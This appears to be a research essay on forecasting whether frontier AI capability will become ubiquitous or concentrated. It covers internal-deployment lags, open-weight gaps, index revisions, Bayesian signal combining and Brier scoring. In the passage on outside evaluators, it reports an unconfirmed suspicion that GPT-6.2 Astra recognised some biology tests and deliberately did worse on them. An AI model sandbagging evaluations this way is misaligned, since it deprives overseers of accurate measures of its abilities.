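A company's faster progress on an index may also have causes other than its private models. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the ECI, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are now about level. As thezvi points out, the recent change in Anthropic's trend might partly reflect it catching up as it gained resources. A forecaster would need to see the leader pull away from rivals with similar budgets before attributing its progress to private models.

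Safety pauses can cancel out a modest speed-up. OpenAI held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August while it tightened security. In early December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks. If all of Anthropic's other progress also stopped for those six weeks, it would lose slightly more than laboratory A gained by working 10 per cent faster for a year. In practice the loss would be smaller, since researchers can do other work while they wait.

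### What outsiders can observe

The delay between first internal use and release is the most direct measure, because it is the D in the formulas above. However, it covers only models that are eventually released. An average of completed delays would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, which has no release date, and so would be too short. Companies can also understate the delay by dating internal use from the finished model when their staff had been using earlier versions.

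System cards offer some information about internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) each have a section on internal deployment. But a card published at release gives outsiders no warning in the months before it. OpenAI's safety rules require safeguards during development for models at the Critical cyber level, but a company can have those safeguards in place without outsiders knowing that the model exists.

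Outside evaluators can test a model before its public release, and their results sometimes differ from the company's. In OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra barely improved on GPT-6 Astra, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and did worse on them, but nobody has confirmed this. Evaluators see only the models a company gives them, and their tests don't show how many copies of a model are working on its successor.

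California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so forecasters can't read them. The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, so a harmless model that doubled the speed of research might never appear in one.

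Outsiders can sometimes infer a hidden ability from what a company publishes. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that OpenAI's October mathematics results had worried leading cryptographers, about seven weeks before the government's warning. Rumours were less accurate. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, records that on 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was virtually certain that the laboratories were withholding cryptographic "bombshells", which was roughly right. Others claimed that a laboratory had cracked RSA, a widely used encryption method, but no evidence of that has appeared.

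## How to test the claim that AI has become ubiquitous

People who claim that AI is now everywhere, or that a few companies control it, usually don't say in advance what would prove them wrong. A forecaster can make each claim testable by turning it into a question with a date and a resolution rule, which names the source and the value that will decide the answer.

### Writing a claim that can fail

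A testable claim must specify a level of ability, a date and a population. This example uses GPT-5's level (150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI), 31 December 2027 and American workers. Every quarter, economists survey these workers about their use of AI.

A model qualifies if it scores at least as high as GPT-5 in the same edition of Epoch AI's table. A fixed threshold of 150 would be riskier, because Epoch may revisit the calibration points that set the scale. Epoch gives no general score to a model with fewer than four benchmark results, so the forecaster has to decide in advance how to treat such models. The simplest choice is to count them as not qualifying.

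Here is one way to write both claims, with illustrative thresholds. Each claim is true only if all its conditions hold on the date.

| Condition | Ubiquity | Concentration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | At least three developers have published the weights of a qualifying model that American firms may legally use | At most one has | Epoch AI's model table, and the text of any ban |
| Price | The cheapest qualifying model costs at most 10 cents per task | Any price | Artificial Analysis's cost per task |
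| Use | AI assists at least 15 per cent of American work hours | Any amount | The quarterly survey of workers |
| Independence | At least five companies with no common owner run and sell a qualifying model for no more than twice the lowest price | At most two do | Posted prices, archived on the date |

The concentration claim has no threshold for price or use because a single dominant company could sell cheaply to everyone. The independence rule counts only companies that run a model themselves, because otherwise twenty resellers of one closed model would satisfy it.

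Both claims can turn out false, for instance if fifty companies sell qualifying models but few workers use them. A forecaster should therefore give "neither" its own probability, to avoid treating all evidence against concentration as evidence for ubiquity.

Artificial Analysis publishes the cost per task for models above fixed thresholds on its Progress Index, so the forecaster has to choose beforehand which threshold represents GPT-5's level. Bick, Blandin and Deming first ran the survey in August 2024 and report it in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025). It covers generative AI of any quality, so some of the hours it counts may involve models weaker than GPT-5.

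Forecasts already exist for the use condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI specialists and experienced forecasters. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* gives the panel's expert forecasts as 4 per cent of American work hours in 2025, 8 per cent in 2027 and 18 per cent in 2030. The 2025 figure is plausible, since the 1.5 hours a week that executives reported is just under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. In log-odds, the expert forecasts rise by about 0.33 a year, more slowly than AI adoption among American firms, which has been rising by 0.50 a year.

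Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a little over a one-in-four chance that the 2027 figure would be 15 per cent or more. The ubiquity claim requires that result and must also pass the other tests, so anyone who accepts the traders' estimate has to give the claim the same chance or a lower one. The estimate is weak evidence, because only about 15 people had traded.

Availability is much further along. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score on 20 April, eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out. datamager, a blogger who built a separate index from Artificial Analysis's data, found that open-weight models had reached GPT-5's level in January, so the choice of index moves the date by three months.

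Nobody can take back published weights, so only a legal ban or a shortage of hosts could now make the concentration claim true at GPT-5's level. The outcome is much less certain if the test keeps the same rules but replaces GPT-5 with Claude Fable 5.2, whose score of 174 was the frontier in November 2026.

### Signals that separate the two claims

Evidence that arrives before the end of 2027 can favour one claim over the other if the claims predict different things.

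The number of developers close to the frontier is one such signal. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that six developers had a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by 17 July 2026, up from two in early June. The top three models came from different developers and were within three points of each other. But the number of developers above a fixed score will rise in almost any future, because slower developers eventually reach it. Counting the developers within, say, four months of the leader would be more informative.

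Another signal is whether private models speed up research only for the companies that own them. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR then reached a different view after examining the company from August to October with access to internal data and staff. According to Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

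When METR added models from other laboratories, its estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. That estimate may be more accurate if Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, or too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models to the tests. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The table sets these two readings beside the ones from the earlier cases.

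| Signal | If ability is becoming ubiquitous | If it is becoming concentrated | Latest reading | Does it separate the claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed level | Falls steeply | Falls steeply if the leader discounts older abilities | Down 5-fold to 13-fold a year, 2023 to 2026 | Hardly |
| Developers above a fixed score | More | More, but slowly | Six in July 2026, up from two in June | Weakly |
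| Unrelated sellers near the lowest price | Many | One or two | Open-weight models were the best value at low and middling cost in November 2025 | Yes |
| Open-weight lag | Stays short or shrinks | Grows | 93 days on 3 December 2026, but 8 to 10 months on private tests earlier in the year | Yes, if the measure stays the same |
| Lag of home-sized models | A year or less | Grows | 10 to 14 months in February 2026 | Partly, because companies can also host larger open models |
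| Restricted cyber ability | Becomes public within months | Stays with chosen customers | About 143 days for exploit development; complete network attacks not yet matched | Yes |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | Rise | Rise | 1.2 billion in September 2026 | Hardly |
| American firms using AI | Rise at every size | Rise mostly among large firms | 25 per cent overall; about 41 per cent of large firms in October 2026 | Only when divided by size |
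| Five largest chip owners' share | Falls | Rises | 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 | At the frontier, but hardly for older levels |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of revenue | Falls | Stays high | More than half in August 2026 | For profits more than for access |
| Research speed-up from private models | Similar at all laboratories | Larger at the leader | About 2 times at Anthropic in October 2026 | Yes, but outsiders can rarely measure it |

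A likelihood ratio expresses how well a signal separates two claims:

likelihood ratio = P(signal if ubiquity is true) / P(signal if concentration is true)

Suppose a forecaster thinks the price of a fixed level of AI ability has a 99 per cent chance of falling at least fivefold in a year if ability is becoming ubiquitous, and a 90 per cent chance if it is becoming concentrated. The first probability is only 1.1 times the second, so if the forecaster started at even odds, seeing the fall should raise their probability of ubiquity only from 50 to 52 per cent.

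If the price didn't fall that much, the ratio would be 1/10, and the same forecaster should lower their estimate to 9 per cent. Falling prices are therefore poor evidence for ubiquity, but a price that stopped falling would be good evidence against it.

The weight of a signal also depends on the level of AI ability the claim is about. Five companies could own 90 per cent of the world's chips while dozens of smaller ones rented enough to run Kimi K2.6, so chip ownership should have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for claims about GPT-5's level. It matters much more for claims about the newest model's level, because few companies can afford to train such a model.

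### Combining the signals

Bayes' rule combines signals by multiplying their ratios:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

A probability equals odds / (1 + odds). The worked example below starts from even prior odds, a probability of 50 per cent. All its probabilities are invented to show the method.

| Signal observed | Probability under ubiquity | Probability under concentration | Likelihood ratio | Ubiquity after this signal |
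|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price of a fixed level falls at least fivefold in a year | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
| A new open-weight model matches a closed one less than 100 days old | 60% | 20% | 3 | 77% |
| Two companies keep more than half of the revenue | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 62% |

The odds are 1 × 1.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.65, which is a probability of 1.65 / 2.65, or 62 per cent. The order of the signals does not affect the result. The calculation assumes that one of the two claims is true, so a forecaster who gives "neither" a 40 per cent chance would apply the 62 per cent only to the remaining 60 per cent.

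The result is sensitive to the forecaster's judgement of each ratio. If the ratio for the open-weight model were 2 instead of 3, the final figure would be 52 per cent. Forecasters should write down their ratios before they see the readings, because afterwards they will be tempted to choose ratios that support what they already believed.

Multiplying is correct only if the signals are independent once we assume that a given claim is true. Suppose the forecaster finds a second index on which the same open-weight model is also less than 100 days behind, and multiplies by 3 again. The odds become 4.95 and the probability jumps to 83 per cent. But both indices test the same models, often on the same benchmarks, so the second result was likely whichever claim is true. The correct ratio for it takes the first result as given:

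LR(B given A) = P(B if A and ubiquity) / P(B if A and concentration)

If these probabilities are 95 and 80 per cent, their ratio is 1.19, and the probability rises from 62 to 66 per cent instead of to 83 per cent.

This mistake is easy to make with the published evidence, because Raschka, yaroslavvb, Dborin and datamager all draw on Artificial Analysis's tests. Four short lags from them are closer to one signal than to four. News reports add even less. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes the same British study of cyber ability that found a lag of 4 to 7 months, so a reader who has already counted the study should give the article a ratio of 1.

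Different kinds of signals can also share a cause. When a developer publishes a strong model's weights, that one decision shortens the lag, lowers prices and increases the number of sellers.

*How far behind are open models?* comes closer to providing two pieces of evidence. Its public and private benchmarks don't overlap, and the lag follows essentially the same trend on both. Its authors say this suggests, but doesn't demonstrate, that the trend is real. But both sets of benchmarks test many of the same models.

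### When the measure changes

The tests that make up an index can change while a forecast about it is still open. datamager noticed that the top score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, even though the best models had improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, because Artificial Analysis had replaced easy tests with harder ones. datamager estimated that one version change cut the worst-hit model's score by as much as half.

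Scores can also seem to rise steadily when the tests behind them have changed. Artificial Analysis revised its index at least four times between July and November 2026, yet the top scores looked like slow, smooth progress: 60 in July, 63 in August and 65 in November.

Some of these revisions matter much more than others. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes version 4.1.1, from August, as a patch that upgraded the AI models it uses as graders, raised scores slightly and left the rankings mostly unchanged. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis swapped one test for another and replaced a third with a much later edition, bringing forward part of what it had planned for version 5. Someone who checked only for a new whole version number would have missed these changes.

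The safest protection against revisions to an index is to compare models on the same day in the same edition. The criterion "an open-weight model scores at least as high as the best closed model" still makes sense after a revision, while "an open-weight model scores at least 60" may not. Measuring a lag in days requires scores for old closed models on the new tests. Globaia stopped using the Intelligence Index for its history of the frontier because version 5 re-scored only the newest models.

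When a rule does need a fixed score, the forecaster can set out in advance what happens after a revision:

1. Use the old version if its publisher still updates it on the resolution date.
2. Otherwise, convert the threshold using models with scores on both versions. If models that scored about 50 on the old version score about 36 on the new one, 50 becomes 36.
3. If fewer than ten models have both scores, use a second index named in the original rule.
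4. If that index has gone too, annul the question.

Epoch refits the ECI, so scores can change between editions. GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5, a gap that could disappear in the next edition. A rule can specify that only the first edition published after the resolution date counts. It can also require a minimum margin, though a two-point margin would exclude Kimi K2.6, which beat GPT-5 by 1.6.

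Some indices try to keep old scores fixed. Artificial Analysis describes its Progress Index as a single scale that stays consistent over time. datamager's index fixes the scores of models it has already rated, with OpenAI's o1 at 1,200, and uses those models to estimate how difficult each new benchmark is. It then uses the benchmarks to score new models, so adding a benchmark doesn't change old scores. However, any early mistake also stays in the index permanently.

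datamager had not published the code, which makes that index a poor choice for settling a forecast. The Progress Index is better, but the rule still needs a fallback in case Artificial Analysis replaces it.

Surveys also change, as the Census Bureau's two new wordings showed. The expert panel's question about work hours allows for this by naming the St. Louis Fed study and letting a panel of experts choose a similar one if necessary. That gives the experts some discretion, but it is better than having no way to settle the question.

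### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

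The squaring rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the true chance is q but announces p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. With absolute differences instead of squares, a forecaster who believed 70 per cent would do best by announcing 100.

When there are three possible outcomes, such as ubiquity, concentration and neither, a forecast's score is the sum of the squared errors for each. A forecaster who gives them probabilities of 25, 5 and 70 per cent scores 0.155 (0.0625 + 0.0025 + 0.09) if neither claim comes true and 1.055 if ubiquity does.

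A few questions aren't enough to reveal small differences in skill. If one of ten events happens, a forecaster who gave each a 13 per cent chance scores 0.091, and one who gave each 10 per cent scores 0.090. Forecasting is also much easier the day before the answer arrives than two years earlier. Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions at about the same time.

### What happened to the zero gap

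Dborin, the founder of Doubleword, extended a trend on the Intelligence Index and forecast that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but he doubted this because his average across 18 benchmarks was flat. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other tests had grown moderately.

On that day, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure. Raschka used a different index from Dborin's, which had since changed version. The forecast failed on both indexes, because Kimi K3.1 Pro also trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points on version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

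| Method available in June 2026 | Predicted lag on 3 December | Error against 93 days |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend on one index | 0 days | 93 days |
| Use the flat average of 18 benchmarks | About 150 days | About 57 days |
| Assume no change from June's 3.4 months | About 103 days | About 10 days |

Assuming no change gave the most accurate prediction, but one date isn't enough to rank the methods, and the predictions are based on different measures. On 4 November, when the lag was 64 days, the same assumption would have missed by 39 days.

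The trend had looked doubtful at the time. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* made a similar graph with the ECI, and the lag did not collapse at the end as it had on the Intelligence Index. When two reasonable measures show a trend going in different directions, a forecaster shouldn't extrapolate either to a precise date.

Nathan Lambert predicts the opposite in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), where he expects American closed laboratories to "clearly draw ahead". Testing this requires a definition of "clearly". One possible definition is that Epoch's average gap for the first half of 2027 exceeds 11 points, the top of its interval for early 2026.

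### Markets and panels

The result of a prediction market can depend heavily on how its question is worded. In Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5*, traders gave an 86 per cent chance that this would happen before the end of 2026. A model qualifies if it performs better in one major category of benchmark. By that standard the answer already appears to be yes, because Kimi K2.6 beat Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's set of agentic tests in April.

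FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026), which appears to be AI-generated, gives only a 13 per cent chance to a much stricter event, in which an open-weight model leads a major general index for at least a quarter of the days in 2027, with ties counting as half a day. It puts the chance of an open-weight model taking first place at all at 35 to 45 per cent. Dividing 13 by the midpoint of that range, 40, implies that a model that reached first place would stay there long enough to meet the stricter test about one time in three.

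Even that may be generous, because FutureSearch cites a median lead of about seven weeks, and open-weight models would need roughly two leads of that length to accumulate 91 days. But the forecast predates Kimi K3, which came within three points of first place in July.

A market can also resolve for the wrong reason. Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* resolves yes if the gap is at most 7 percentage points at the end of 2026, and traders put the chance at 49 per cent. When the question was written, the frontier score was 59.4 and the open-weight score was 51.1. No model can score above 100, so once an open-weight model reaches 93 the answer must be yes, even if closed models are far ahead on everything the test doesn't cover. datamager already regards GPQA as too easy to distinguish the best models.

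Metaculus, a forecasting website, has settled two relevant questions. Its *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asked whether an open-source model would have GPT-4's capabilities before 2027. The answer was yes, and the 63 forecasters' combined probability was 99 per cent. That forecast earns a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but the score is little evidence of foresight unless the forecasters were already confident when the question opened.

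The other question shows that rules are harder to write for a moving frontier. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked about several years, and 126 people made forecasts. Metaculus resolved 2024 as no and 2025 as yes, then annulled 2026 before the date arrived. The best open-weight model on 1 January 2025 was DeepSeek-V3, which trailed the closed models by at least three months on the estimates given earlier. The question's "frontier" must therefore have included models somewhat behind the best.

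The Forecasting Research Institute has mostly asked its panel about AI's abilities and effects. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round that bears on concentration, covering company valuations and the building of very large data centres. The highlights of the spring 2026 round don't mention open-weight models.

That round did ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined partly by price. The system must be commercially available, outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in their jobs, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming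 they do, the median date was 2050. Someone who held both median views would put the chance by 2050 at about 40 per cent.

AGI could meet this definition without becoming ubiquitous. One company could be its only seller, and if it cost five times as much as a human worker, most employers would have little reason to buy it.

Experts also disagree a lot, which median forecasts don't show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

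Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have tended to be too low. According to Globaia, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project in August 2026 saw less than a 4 per cent chance of progress as fast as METR estimated at Anthropic that autumn. If METR's central estimate is right, that forecast's Brier score is above 0.92, where the worst possible score is 1.

The expert panel was similarly surprised. In April and May it forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which only customers chosen by Anthropic could use.
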